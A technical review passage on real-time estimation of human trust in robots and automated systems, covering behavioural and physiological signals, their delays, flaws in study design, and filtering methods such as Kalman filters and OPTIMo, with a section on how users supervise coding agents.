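The speed of a person's response gives more detail than whether they intervened. Kaniarasu and colleagues looked for such signals in recordings of the slalom runs, where participants could switch between full autonomy and shared control. The robot's reliability dropped at set points, and an audio warning followed each wrong turn. The two candidate signals were the time from the latest warning to a change of mode and the number of warnings since the previous change.

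Participants who had more warnings before they switched modes had lower trust scores after the run. The correlation was −0.40, so warnings accounted for about 16% of the variation in trust. But only 39 of the 400 mode changes followed a warning, so a robot that relied on warnings would get no trust reading from the other 90%.

The same participants used full autonomy more, although they trusted the robot less. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggested that people facing repeated failures could not tell the robot's mistakes from their own and chose the easier way to drive. The participants also responded more slowly to the latest warning, perhaps because they had stopped paying attention to the alarms. A slow response can therefore accompany low trust, although under a simple rule it would count as a sign that the operator was content to let the robot carry on.

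Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, measured smaller actions during closer teamwork. Fourteen people each completed 16 cycles of a mixing task. At a cue, the participant moved a beaker into position and held it steady while a robot arm brought a second beaker and poured from it. Participants were told that the contents were hazardous chemicals, though they were actually coarse salt. Sensors recorded how long after the robot the person started to move, how closely their hand speed matched the robot's, and how far their head moved.

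After each cycle, participants compared the robot's latest movement with their favorite so far and chose the one that better promoted trust. The best classifier predicted 84% of these choices. It used averages over a whole cycle, and the robot took 5 to 10 seconds to reach the pouring position, so this kind of classifier could provide a trust estimate within seconds.

However, the accuracy figure may be too optimistic for new operators. The experiment produced only 210 real comparisons, and the researchers added 630 synthetic ones, labelled according to the nearest real examples. The paper describes adding these before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test set probably contained close copies of training examples. The classifier also predicts which of two movements someone prefers, not how much they trust the robot. Campagna and colleagues have not yet tested it in a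 robot that adapts during the task.

Reaction time influenced the predictions most, but both faster and much slower reactions predicted less trust in the new movement. Better-matched speeds and more head movement predicted more trust, the latter possibly because wary people froze. A robot that treated every slow start as distrust would often be right, but it would miss people who hurry because they are uneasy.

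### Do fewer interventions mean more trust?

The largest records of people supervising autonomous systems now come from software. A coding agent is an AI program that edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf. Users can approve each action in advance or let the agent work and interrupt it when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise the company's own agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.)

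If approving fewer actions in advance shows more trust, experienced users both trusted the agent more and interrupted it more. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. People who check every action beforehand have little reason to interrupt, but if they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Because the comparison is between people with different amounts of experience, some of the difference may come from who keeps using the product.

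Independent records do not show the same rise in interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. The share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable over time. These figures follow calendar time rather than each person's experience, so they don't contradict Anthropic's, but they show that people handed over much more work without clearly changing how often they interrupted.

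Interventions sometimes fall as autonomy grows. Among Anthropic staff, interventions dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better performance could explain that drop even if staff trusted the agent no more than before on a given task.

Many interruptions have little to do with distrust. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, users stepped in to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, because they had already received enough help in 7%, and because they had changed their minds about what they wanted in 5%. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Unclear instructions can cause that as easily as a poor agent can. Experts also set off more agent actions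 with each message, about 12 compared with about 5 for novices in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Counting interruptions per message would therefore give a different estimate of the same person's trust than counting them per action.

A lack of objections can also come from habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but reject 39% of its plans. The company also had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. They blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. A program that counted each approval as evidence of trust would have raised its trust estimate as the testers became less attentive.

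If operators intervene more as their trust rises, a program that treats interventions as a sign of low trust turns corrective feedback into reinforcing feedback. Suppose the inspection robot's operator comes to trust it more, starts to supervise by interrupting, and so intervenes more often. The trust estimate falls and the robot keeps to easier stretches, where it drives better, so the operator's trust rises further. As this repeats, the robot drifts towards driving almost nothing, even though the operator has come to trust it nearly completely.

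The software records contain no direct measurements of trust, so they cannot show whether this happens from minute to minute. But people changed how they supervised over hundreds of sessions, so a program calibrated on an operator's first week could misestimate that operator's trust months later.

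## Gaze and bodily signals

Eye trackers, skin sensors and scalp electrodes can gather evidence about trust without making the operator stop to answer questions. They also keep recording while the operator does nothing, which is when a count of interventions is hardest to interpret. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* gives another reason to use these signals. Two people may both decide to rely on a machine even though one finds it much less trustworthy, and their behaviour alone would not reveal the difference.

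The sensors also sample quickly. Du, Yang and Zhou (2020) recorded drivers' gaze 120 times a second and their pulse and skin conductance 128 times a second in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*. But a trust estimate based on such recordings can be as out of date as one based on questionnaires.

### A delay budget

A delay budget lists every delay and adds them up. For these signals, the first delay is the body's response time. After a scrape, the operator's sweat glands take a few seconds to respond, and heart rate can take longer.

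The analysis window is the stretch of recording that a program condenses into one figure. If the program averages the last 25 seconds and updates that average every second or so, the data behind each figure are 12.5 seconds old on average. If it waits for each window to close before starting the next, the robot uses the same figure for 25 seconds, which adds another 12.5 seconds on average.

Processing covers filtering, removing blinks and running the model. For the inspection robot, this again takes an illustrative 1 second.

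The last entry comes from training. A program learns to estimate trust from labeled stretches of recording, where the label is usually a trust rating that the program should reproduce. If the labels lag behind changes in trust, the program can learn to lag too.

A shorter window reduces the delay but makes the estimate noisier. Taking more readings per second doesn't solve this, because successive readings mostly repeat the same information.

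### Gaze

People tend to watch a machine less when they trust it more. *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 30 people in a simulated self-driving car who also searched for letters on a touchscreen. In some sessions, a voice warned of stopped vehicles ahead. Drivers looked at the road 18% of the time without the warnings and 12% with the simplest warnings, and their trust scores rose from 27.8 to 30.6. The voice may also have given them less reason to look, regardless of how much they trusted the car.

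Each of those percentages covers a session of about 10 minutes. The drivers switched between the road and elsewhere about 0.4 times a second, so they looked at the road roughly once every five seconds. In 30 seconds, a tracker taking 120 readings a second would collect 3,600 readings but record only about six looks. Suppose the looks and the gaps between them vary randomly in length, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean. A percentage measured over 30 seconds would then have an error of about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between the sessions. Reducing the error to 2 points would take nearly seven minutes of readings.

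The eyes react quickly. Du and colleagues studied 102 drivers who heard an alert to take over from a simulated car, either 4 or 7 seconds before they needed to act. Drivers with less time blinked less, a difference that appeared 2 seconds after the alert and lasted through the fourth second. Two seconds is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag in eye behaviour, although these drivers were responding to an alert and their trust may not have changed.

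Gaze also depends on what else people have to do. Drivers in the same study looked at the road less when their memory task was harder. Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, tested 14 people in a real car on a closed track. While naming colours on a phone, participants glanced at the road 0.34 times a second at 50 km/h and 0.25 times at 30 km/h, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly between the speeds.

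Less watching could also go with less trust, the reverse of the usual relationship. At 50 km/h, drivers with no other task looked at the road for about 16 seconds on average and rated their trust 4.2 out of 5. When they had to type a text backwards, they looked for about 1 second and rated it 2.7. A program that treated less watching as a sign of more trust would have ranked the two situations in the wrong order.

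When the inspection robot hands over a stretch of the route, the operator has to watch the camera view to steer. If the program counts this as a sign of distrust, the trust estimate falls and the robot hands over more, so the operator watches more. This reinforcing feedback can push the robot's share of the driving towards zero even if the operator's trust stays constant. The program can avoid this by measuring gaze only while the robot drives, but it then collects little evidence if the robot rarely drives, as also happens when it counts interventions.

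### Skin conductance

Skin conductance is how easily a small current passes through the skin, and it rises when the sweat glands become active. In *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) Morphologies and Prediction of Engagement*, the rise began an average of 2.87 seconds after a video replaced a grey screen. The averages for the three videos ranged from about 2 to 4 seconds. In Du and colleagues' study, the fast-changing part of the signal peaked 5 seconds after the alert.

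The response then takes time to fade. A likely explanation, according to *Dynamic causal modeling of spontaneous fluctuations in skin conductance*, is that sweat pores open and close rapidly, while the sweat left on the skin evaporates slowly. Researchers therefore analyse several seconds after each event. *Deceptive Intentions* used the period from 2 to 13 seconds after a question. When events are closer together than that, the responses overlap, according to *Time-series analysis for rapid event-related skin conductance responses*. Two scrapes 4 seconds apart could look like one long response.

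A program can partly separate them. Bach, Flandin and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling event-related skin conductance responses*, found that a single response shape for each person explained much of the variation in that person's responses. A program could use this shape to estimate when each response began, but it couldn't detect a response before the skin started to react. Bach and colleagues also found that the signal varied more when nothing was happening than their model's errors did during responses. It may therefore be harder for a robot to tell a reaction to a scrape from a spontaneous fluctuation than to work out when the reaction began.

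Many things besides trust affect how much people sweat. *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing* attributes skin responses to brain processes involved in large movements, muscle tone, fine motor control, temperature regulation, emotion and attention. Taking hold of a joystick involves several of these at once. In *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) had participants keep their hands still on a desk in a room at 22 to 23 °C, conditions that a factory control room might not match.

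Chen, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human–Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions*, had people trace shapes with a robot under 18 combinations of temperature, noise and light. Performance stayed stable, but people's bodies worked harder to maintain it. A robot that adjusts its autonomy to estimated trust could therefore mistake the effects of heat for a loss of trust.

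A robot also disturbs the signal when it changes mode. In Du and colleagues' study, skin activity was higher after the takeover alert than before it, and a more urgent alert raised it further from the fifth to the ninth second. If the inspection robot treated this rise as distrust of its driving, each handover could trigger another. Ignoring the first 10 seconds after every mode change would help, but the robot would get no new evidence during that time.

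### Heart rate and its variability

Heart rate responds more slowly. In Du and colleagues' study, more drivers had a rising heart rate after the alert in heavy traffic than in light traffic, but the difference appeared only after 12 seconds and lasted until about 27 seconds.

The direction of the change also varied. Heart rate rose by at least 2 beats a minute in 43% of the takeovers, fell by at least that much in 26%, and changed less in the rest. A program would therefore have to learn how each operator's heart responds, and the same operator might respond differently next time.

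Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between successive beats. It usually falls when mental workload rises, as it did during Du and colleagues' harder memory task. Measuring it requires many beats. At 80 beats a minute, a 3-second window contains four beats and so only three intervals, while a 25-second window contains about 33 beats. Du and colleagues used periods of about 90 seconds.

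Petersen and colleagues found no significant differences in skin conductance or heart rate variability between their sessions, although trust ratings and gaze did differ. Kohn and colleagues consider both exploratory measures that will probably never be more than moderately correlated with trust. They expect these measures to work best in stressful situations, where trusting a partner would bring real relief.

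Mode changes are especially disruptive for such a slow signal. The two-mode robot with a 20-second delay stays in each mode for about 35 seconds. Discarding heart rate data for 27 seconds after every change would lose 77% of the recording, while discarding skin conductance data for 10 seconds would lose 29%.

### Brain activity

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages on the scalp, and the body adds almost no delay to the signal. Kohn and colleagues note that neural measures can detect a change very soon after it happens, before the person has decided to act on it.

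The relevant brain activity is hard to isolate. Researchers often average responses to many repetitions of the same event, so that unrelated activity cancels out. Akash and colleagues considered this impractical for a robot, because suitable events are hard to identify during real work. They instead used 1-second windows that overlapped by half, taken only from the time between a message on the screen and the participant's response.

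*An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten people checked an automated system's reports of troop movements in satellite data and rated their trust every 30 seconds. A program analysed their EEG in 2-second windows, then summarised the windows before each rating. Its trust estimates had an average correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, compared with 0.49 for a linear model with memory and 0.36 for one without.

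Qin and colleagues tested each person's model on whole trials left out of its training, which is stricter than testing it on scattered readings from trials it was trained on. But they revised the model's estimates using data from later in the same trial, which a working robot would not yet have. The model can also run without later data, and it would have to be tested that way to show how late its estimates are.

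One participant's ratings in that study swung across 76% of the scale during a trial and changed by an average of more than a fifth of the scale from one rating to the next. The system did not adjust its autonomy to trust, so trust ratings can oscillate without an allocation loop, perhaps because the person reacts strongly to each success and failure.

Movement also adds error to EEG recordings. Akash and colleagues discarded two electrodes near the front of the head because eye movements and blinks contaminated their signals. An operator who has just taken over moves their eyes and hands more, so the recording is likely to be worst when the robot most needs it to assess whether the handover was right. A handover also changes the operator's attention and workload, which both affect EEG.

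### Pupil size

In Longtin and Milton's experiment, the pupil began to react to light after about 0.3 seconds. How soon it would respond to a change in trust is unknown, and none of the main trust-prediction studies described below used pupil data.

Pupils also widen with mental effort, as Du and colleagues note from earlier research, so a difficult corner could widen them whether or not the operator trusts the robot to take it. The operator's pupils shrink when the screen gets brighter, for example when the inspection robot drives out of a dark passage or a handover brings up a brighter display. A program could correct for this by measuring the screen's brightness, but it would also need to know where on the screen the operator was looking.

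### Total delay for each signal

Each delay in the table is the sum of the body's lag, the average age of the data in the window and 1 second of processing. It excludes the time taken to change mode and any delay learned from the labels. For skin conductance, the lag is measured to the peak of the response. The delays are given as ranges because researchers have used windows of different lengths. Shorter windows generally give noisier estimates.

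| Signal | Body's lag | Window | Average age of the data in the window | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 2 s | 25 s to 10 min | 12.5 s to 5 min | 16 s to 5 min |
| Skin conductance | 5 s | 3 to 25 s | 1.5 to 12.5 s | 8 to 19 s |
| Heart rate | 12 s | 3 to 25 s | 1.5 to 12.5 s | 15 to 26 s |
| Heart rate variability | Not known | 25 to 90 s | 12.5 to 45 s | 14 to 46 s, plus the lag |
| EEG | Under 1 s | 1 to 30 s | 0.5 to 15 s | 2 to 17 s |
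| Pupil size | 0.3 s for light, unknown for trust | 25 s (assumed) | 12.5 s | About 14 s |

The inspection robot also needs 6 seconds to change mode. With a 25-second gaze window, its delay would be about 22 seconds, compared with 30 seconds with questionnaires. If we treat the 22 seconds as a fixed delay, each peak in trust is 24% as high as the one before, compared with 54% with questionnaires. Using gaze would therefore make the oscillation fade noticeably faster, provided that 25 seconds of gaze data gave a good enough estimate of trust.

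Suppose heart rate variability has a bodily lag of 12 seconds, as heart rate does, and the robot measures it over a running 90-second window. The data are on average over a minute old by the time the robot changes mode. As with the running count of interventions, the swings still die out, but each is only about 9% smaller than the last.

### Three attempts to predict trust

Ayoub and colleagues trained a program on gaze, skin conductance and heart data from their driving simulator. It used a summary of the 25 seconds before each trust rating to predict whether the rating would be at least 5 out of 10, and was right 81.6% of the time.

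That is less impressive than it looks, because 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings were 5 or higher. A program that always predicted trust would have been right 78.3% of the time. When the researchers used equal numbers of high and low ratings, guessing would have given 50% accuracy. The actual accuracy was 74.8%, so the signals clearly carried some information about the ratings.

In the model, higher skin conductance went with higher trust, whereas earlier research had linked it with lower trust, so it is hard to say what the signal reflected. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that drivers with a reliable car may have got more excited about the Tetris game they were playing. A robot using this model might therefore get wrong trust estimates for an operator who wasn't playing Tetris.

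In *PPTP*, Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025) had 30 people take turns with a robot to build structures from ten blocks. They recorded heart and skin signals in 3-second windows and shoulder-muscle activity in 216-millisecond windows. Participants answered a trust questionnaire after each block, and the researchers assumed trust stayed constant between questionnaires. Using these signals and a record of how well the blocks were placed, a program predicted trust with 81.1% accuracy on a three-level scale and 74.3% on a seven-level scale.

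Classifying trust into three levels was 78.5% accurate from bodily signals alone and 73.1% accurate from the building record alone. Ratings of trust and workload both rose with task difficulty, even though the hardest version turned the camera images upside down. A program that had mainly learned to recognise mental effort would therefore have predicted trust well. In a factory where harder corners lower trust, the same program could predict that trust is rising when it is falling.

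*Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (Shamszare and Choudhury, 2025) used facial video and skin conductance to predict whether people would follow advice from an AI or from a human in an app for assessing attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The label was the person's choice, so the study avoided the problem of ratings held constant. Accuracy was 83% with data from 6 to 3 seconds before the decision and 75% with data from the last 3 seconds.

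This is evidence that people show signs of a decision before they act. A robot that recognised distrust a few seconds before a takeover could slow down or explain its plan, which might make the takeover unnecessary.

But the test set contained only 12 decisions, so the windows differed by one correct prediction, 10 against 9. Always predicting that people would follow the AI would have been correct 8 times. Two of the models that used only facial data also got 10 right with data from the last 3 seconds. The study therefore can't show that the earlier window is better.

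The researchers also placed both windows by counting back from a decision whose time they knew. A working robot has no advance notice that its operator will decide something in six seconds, so it would have to run the program continuously, including during long periods when no decision followed. The study doesn't show how many false alarms that would cause.

### Ratings held constant can hide the delay

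Guo and colleagues' labels make it impossible to tell whether their program detects changes in trust within a few seconds, even though it uses 3-second windows.

Suppose the inspection robot's operator rates their trust as 0.6 and the robot scrapes a pipe immediately afterwards. The operator's trust starts to fall towards 0.3 and has reached 0.48 by the next rating, 30 seconds later. If the researcher holds each rating constant until the next one, every label during those 30 seconds is 0.6.

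A perfect sensor would track the fall in trust, so its estimates would differ from the labels by 0.06 on average and by 0.12 at the end. A program that repeated the last rating without using the sensors would match the labels exactly. Because training rewards matching the labels, it would favour the late estimate over the correct one.

Ayoub and colleagues applied each rating to the period before it, which creates the opposite error. If the car makes a mistake 20 seconds into a 25-second window, the label for the whole window reflects the driver's trust after the mistake. The program then learns to associate lowered trust with a recording made mostly before trust fell.

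Akash and colleagues labeled trust using the experiment's design instead of ratings. Their 45 participants judged reports from a simulated obstacle detector that was either always right or right half the time. Every recording from the reliable trials was labeled as trust, and every recording from the faulty trials as distrust. The label therefore changes as soon as the detector becomes faulty, before the participant can notice. Ayoub and colleagues cite an accuracy of 78.6% for the resulting program, but this measures how well it distinguished the two conditions and doesn't directly measure how quickly trust changed within them.

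Faster sensors can't make up for infrequent trust ratings. A program trained and tested on ratings taken 30 seconds apart might follow changes in trust within 5 seconds, but the researcher can't confirm this from the ratings alone and needs an independent record of how trust changed between them.

### High accuracy with a long delay

Accuracy is a poor guide to delay even when the labels are right. Suppose an operator's trust switches between high and low once every 10 minutes, and a program detects each switch 30 seconds late but makes no other mistakes. It is wrong for 30 of every 600 seconds, so its accuracy is 95%. With a one-minute delay, its accuracy would still be 90%. Another program that responds at once but gets one reading in five wrong at random would be only 80% accurate, yet averaging a few of its readings could make it far more useful to a robot.

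The way researchers split their data into training and test sets can hide the delay completely. In a shuffled split, the program trains on randomly chosen windows and is tested on the rest. If it trained on the windows just before and after a test window, it can interpolate between them without detecting a change. Guo and colleagues do not describe how they split their data. Their windows for different signals end together and the muscle windows move forward by about a tenth of a second, so neighbouring 3-second windows probably share about 96% of their data. A shuffled split would put nearly identical windows in both sets.

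A related concern is that, for a familiar participant and task, a program could use the block count in their building record to look up the rating. The record changes when a block lands, which is also when the participant gives a new rating.

Pooling data from different people has a similar effect. Ayoub and colleagues combined all the drivers' ratings and do not mention keeping each driver's together when they split the data. The most important measurement in their model was maximum heart rate, and people's resting heart rates differ. Part of the model's accuracy could therefore have come from identifying drivers who generally trusted the car, rather than from detecting changes in a driver's trust.

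### How to measure detection delay

A proper test would change the robot's behaviour at a known time and measure how long the program takes to respond. The inspection robot could drive well for several minutes and then start scraping pipes, at a different time in each session. The researcher would run the program on people or whole sessions it had not trained on, giving it only the data available at each moment.

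The test also needs a limit on false alarms, because a program that signals a loss of trust every few seconds will always detect a real one quickly. The researcher could set each program to raise at most one false alarm an hour while the robot drives steadily, and then compare their delays. The slowest detections and the missed changes matter as much as the average delay, because a single very late correction can start a swing. Recoveries need a separate test, since a program may detect lost trust sooner than regained trust.

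Measuring the program's delay from the first scrape would overstate it, because trust itself takes time to change. In the model, trust takes 24 seconds to fall from 0.6 to 0.5 after the scrape. If an alarm set at 0.5 goes off after 40 seconds, the program's delay is the other 16 seconds.

To know when trust crossed 0.5 in real people, a researcher needs frequent ratings, but collecting them would disturb the task. The researcher can instead ask each person once after the scrape, at different times for different people. If some answer after 5 seconds, others after 10, and so on, the average rating at each time traces the fall in trust much more finely than any one person's ratings could. This gives the average delay for the group, but individuals may differ widely.

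The same experiment should include changes that ought not to trigger the alarm. While the robot keeps driving equally well, the researcher could add a second task, warm the room, change the brightness of the screen or hand over the controls. It would also help to run a program that uses only the robot's driving record. If that program detects a change in the driving just as soon, the bodily sensors do not make detection faster.

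### Using a signal to decide when to ask

A signal too ambiguous to set the robot's autonomy could still help time a questionnaire. When skin conductance jumps or the operator's gaze suddenly returns to the camera view, the robot could ask how much the operator trusts it, so the operator wouldn't have to notice the change in trust first. The answer would then set the trust estimate, so a hot room or an exciting game would lead to an unnecessary question rather than an unwanted change of autonomy.

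The robot could ask about the operator's trust roughly 20 seconds after skin conductance peaks and again 20 seconds after that, because at the peak itself trust would barely have started to change. It could leave the operator alone while the signals were steady, but it would still need to ask an occasional scheduled question, because trust can drift slowly without producing a jump in the signals.

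## Smoothing and prediction

A program can read gaze or skin conductance every second or two, but each reading is a poor guide to trust. The simplest remedy is to smooth the readings, which makes the estimate steadier but more out of date. The program can also use a model of how trust changes, either to decide how much weight to give a new reading or to estimate how trust has changed since an old one.

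### Two simple filters

A moving average over W seconds is the mean of the readings from the last W seconds. If it contains N readings with independent errors, the standard deviation of its error is 1/√N that of a single reading. The readings are W/2 seconds old on average.

An exponential filter keeps only its last estimate and moves it part of the way towards each new reading:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (reading − old estimate)

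If readings arrive every h seconds, a filter with time constant θ gives each new reading a weight of a = 1 − e^(−h/θ). The filter reduces the error to √(a/(2 − a)) of its original size, but the data it uses are about θ seconds old on average.

Suppose the inspection robot gets a reading every 2 seconds with an error of 0.1. A 60-second moving average and an exponential filter with a θ of 30 seconds both cut the error to 0.018, and both have an average age of about 30 seconds. After a sudden change, the exponential filter gets halfway to the new level in 21 seconds, while the moving average takes 30. But the moving average reaches the new level after 60 seconds, when the exponential filter still has 14% of the way to go.

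The choice of filter may matter little to the people using the system. Kowalski (2023), in *Adapting Automated Vehicle Behavior*, compared eight algorithms for processing readings from a continuous trust slider for an adaptive car in a driving simulation. Seven used the most frequent value in a batch of readings, and the eighth passed values on in the order they arrived. The eighth detected the most changes, but the algorithms did not differ significantly.

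### Does more smoothing make autonomy less stable?

Smoothing makes the trust estimate older, which can cause swings in the robot's autonomy, but it also weakens the robot's response to fast changes. That weaker response is why the running count of interventions did not make the swings grow.

Take the exponential filter first, with no other delay. Let x be the gap between trust and its resting level of 0.6, and f the filtered version of that gap. Then

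τ dx/dt = −x − K f

θ df/dt = x − f

For e^(st) to be a solution, s must satisfy τθs² + (τ + θ)s + 1 + K = 0. All the coefficients of this quadratic are positive, so both roots have negative real parts and any disturbance dies out. An exponential filter alone therefore cannot make the swings grow, whatever θ and K are.

A moving average can, but only at a high loop gain. A steady wave of frequency ω now has to satisfy

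1 + K sin(ωW)/(ωW) = 0

The ratio sin(y)/y never falls below −0.217, so the equation has no solution unless K is at least 1/0.217, or about 4.6. The inspection robot's K is 3, so no window length makes its swings grow. If K were 5, windows between about 129 and 358 seconds would make them grow. Longer windows would be stable again, because they average out nearly the whole swing.

Real robots have delays besides those from smoothing. The table shows how much of this other delay the inspection robot can tolerate before its swings grow. The second column shows the estimate a designer would get by subtracting the average age of the smoothed data from the critical delay of 41 seconds.

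| Average age of the smoothed data | Tolerable delay if smoothing were pure delay | With a moving average | With an exponential filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 41 s | 41 s | 41 s |
| 10 s | 31 s | 32 s | 36 s |
| 30 s | 11 s | 24 s | 40 s |
| 60 s | None | 20 s | 52 s |

A 30-second exponential filter barely reduces the robot's tolerance for delay, and a 60-second one increases it, because the filter shrinks swings as well as delaying them. Without smoothing, the robot's swing at its critical delay lasts 133 seconds. The 30-second exponential filter delays a swing of this length by only 20 seconds and reduces it to 58% of its height. A moving average whose data have the same average age delays it by the full 30 seconds and reduces it to 70%.

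Sources other than averaging caused 20 of the robot's original 30 seconds of delay. With those 20 seconds and no smoothing, each peak in trust is 18% as high as the one before. Adding the 30-second exponential filter raises this to 30%, while adding the 60-second moving average instead raises it to 83%. Both filters remove the same amount of noise, so the exponential filter is the better choice here.

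### When trust hardly returns by itself

These results depend on trust drifting back to its resting level on its own. If an operator responds to the robot's performance as strongly as before but trust otherwise stays where it is, trust in the inspection robot changes at a rate of −0.05 per second times the gap between the estimate and 0.6, because K/τ is 3/60.

Without smoothing, the swings grow when the delay exceeds a quarter of a swing, which is π/(2 × 0.05), or about 31 seconds. With a 30-second exponential filter, the steady wave has to satisfy

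ω√(1 + (30ω)²) = 0.05

which gives an ω of 0.035 per second. The filter itself then uses up just over half of the permitted quarter of a swing, and the remaining tolerance is about 22 seconds.

A moving average delays a wave by half the window, so it reaches the quarter-swing limit when the window is half a swing long. At that point it passes on 2/π of the wave's height, so the frequency is 0.05 × 2/π, or 0.032 radians per second, and half a swing lasts about 99 seconds. A moving average longer than that makes the swings grow even if the robot has no other delay.

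Smoothing therefore reduces stability for this operator but mostly does not for the original one. A designer would have to know how trust behaves when the robot's performance is steady, which researchers can learn only from long, uneventful sessions.

### The price of a stable filter

A stable loop can still respond slowly, as the running count of interventions did. Suppose a leak again lowers the trust the robot deserves by 0.2, and smoothing is the only delay. Without a filter, trust settles 0.05 below its old level. With a 30-second exponential filter, trust drops to 0.07 below its old level after 44 seconds, then recovers to the same final level.

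With a 300-second filter, trust falls by 0.13 in a minute and a half. After four minutes it is still 0.065 below its old level. There is hardly any oscillation, so an engineer who checked only for that would approve the filter, even though the operator watched the robot scrape pipes for several minutes before it gave up enough of the route.

Smoothing treats all changes in the trust readings alike. A drop is much more believable just after the robot has obviously scraped something than when it has no apparent cause, but smoothing slows the response to both equally. Taking the scrape into account requires a model of how such events affect trust.

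### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter combines a prediction with a measurement and weights each by its uncertainty. For a single trust level, it repeats two steps.

First, the program predicts trust from its last estimate and what the robot has just done. It also increases the uncertainty of the prediction, because the model is incomplete. Suppose that after a scrape, the predicted trust is 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

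Then a reading arrives, say 0.70 with an error of 0.2. The gain is the share of the total variance that belongs to the prediction:

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2

The program moves its estimate a fifth of the way from 0.55 to 0.70, giving 0.58, and its uncertainty falls to 0.089.

If the model always predicts no change and the gain stays constant, this is equivalent to the exponential filter. With a gain of 0.2 and a reading every 10 seconds, the data in the estimate would be 40 seconds old on average. A better model removes the lag for changes it predicts correctly, such as a loss of trust after a scrape, but not for changes it leaves out.

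Jeevanandam and Jain list several Kalman filters for trust in their review of estimators. One estimates drivers' trust in a simulated self-driving car that warns of obstacles but cannot steer round them. It predicts how trust changes after each correct warning, false alarm or missed obstacle, then corrects the estimate using the share of time the driver looks at a visual search game, the share of time the automation is on, and how fast the driver scores points in the game. *Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving* (2025) applies the same kind of filter to driving behaviour.

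For the obstacle-warning version, 80 people each took part in two drives with 12 events. The model was fitted to data from 76 of them and tested on the other four. On a 100-point scale, its typical error was below 10 points for one of those four and below 20 for the other three.

Those errors are large compared with the changes in trust that the filter was meant to track. After each event, drivers chose one of five answers, from a significant decrease in trust to a significant increase. The researchers converted each answer into a change of 0, 3 or 6 points and worked backwards from a questionnaire at the end of the drive, so trust could change by no more than 6 points per event. Much of the error came from a poor starting estimate. The estimates improved as the drive went on, though for one driver 12 events were too few to correct the error.

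The filter is also slower than the term "real-time estimator" suggests. A drive took 10 to 15 minutes, so events came about once a minute. The program averages each behaviour between events, so it doesn't have the full evidence about trust after one event until the next one happens. One driver reported less trust after a false alarm but spent more time on the game, and the estimate rose. In that case, a car that adjusted its autonomy to this filter would have responded about a minute late and in the wrong direction.

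### OPTIMo

*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) presents OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), which estimates how much a supervisor trusts a robot, such as an aerial drone. It bases the estimate on the robot's performance, the supervisor's interventions and occasional trust ratings.

OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, a chain of probability models with one for each time step. Such a network can store a probability for every level of trust, whereas a basic Kalman filter stores only a best guess and its uncertainty. At each step, the program shifts the probabilities toward higher or lower trust according to the robot's performance. It then multiplies each one by the probability of the supervisor's latest action at that level of trust, and rescales them to add up to one.

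This suits interventions, which either happen or don't. An operator may not intervene because of high trust or because of a busy moment, and the program can allow for both explanations. Xu trained a separate OPTIMo model for each user, which avoids treating everyone as the average user but requires data from each new operator.

Another group, Guo and Yang (2020), tested OPTIMo in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* and found an average error of 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models they compared normally use different variables, so they changed OPTIMo to use the robot's performance history and leave out operator behaviour such as interventions. That error is therefore a poor measure of the full program's accuracy, because OPTIMo was designed to learn from operator behaviour.

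### Estimators that count successes and failures

Guo and Yang's own estimator uses a Beta distribution, a probability curve confined to values between 0 and 1. Two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, determine its shape. After each success the program adds a weight w_s to α, and after each failure it adds a weight w_f to β. The trust estimate is

α / (α + β)

For most people, the fitted weight for failures was larger than the weight for successes, so a failure usually lowered trust more than a success raised it.

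The test data came from 39 people who steered four simulated drones and checked the drones' reports of threats. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, at roughly two trials a minute. To predict one person's trust, the program learned from the other 38 people and from that person's first 10 ratings. It then received the drones' result after every trial but a trust rating only after every tenth.

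The program's average error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model. Its error was 0.085 when it got a rating every 25 trials and 0.059 when it got one every 2 trials, so asking about 12 times as often reduced the error by less than a third. Most participants' trust settled during the session, so simply repeating the last rating might have done nearly as well, but the paper does not report that comparison.

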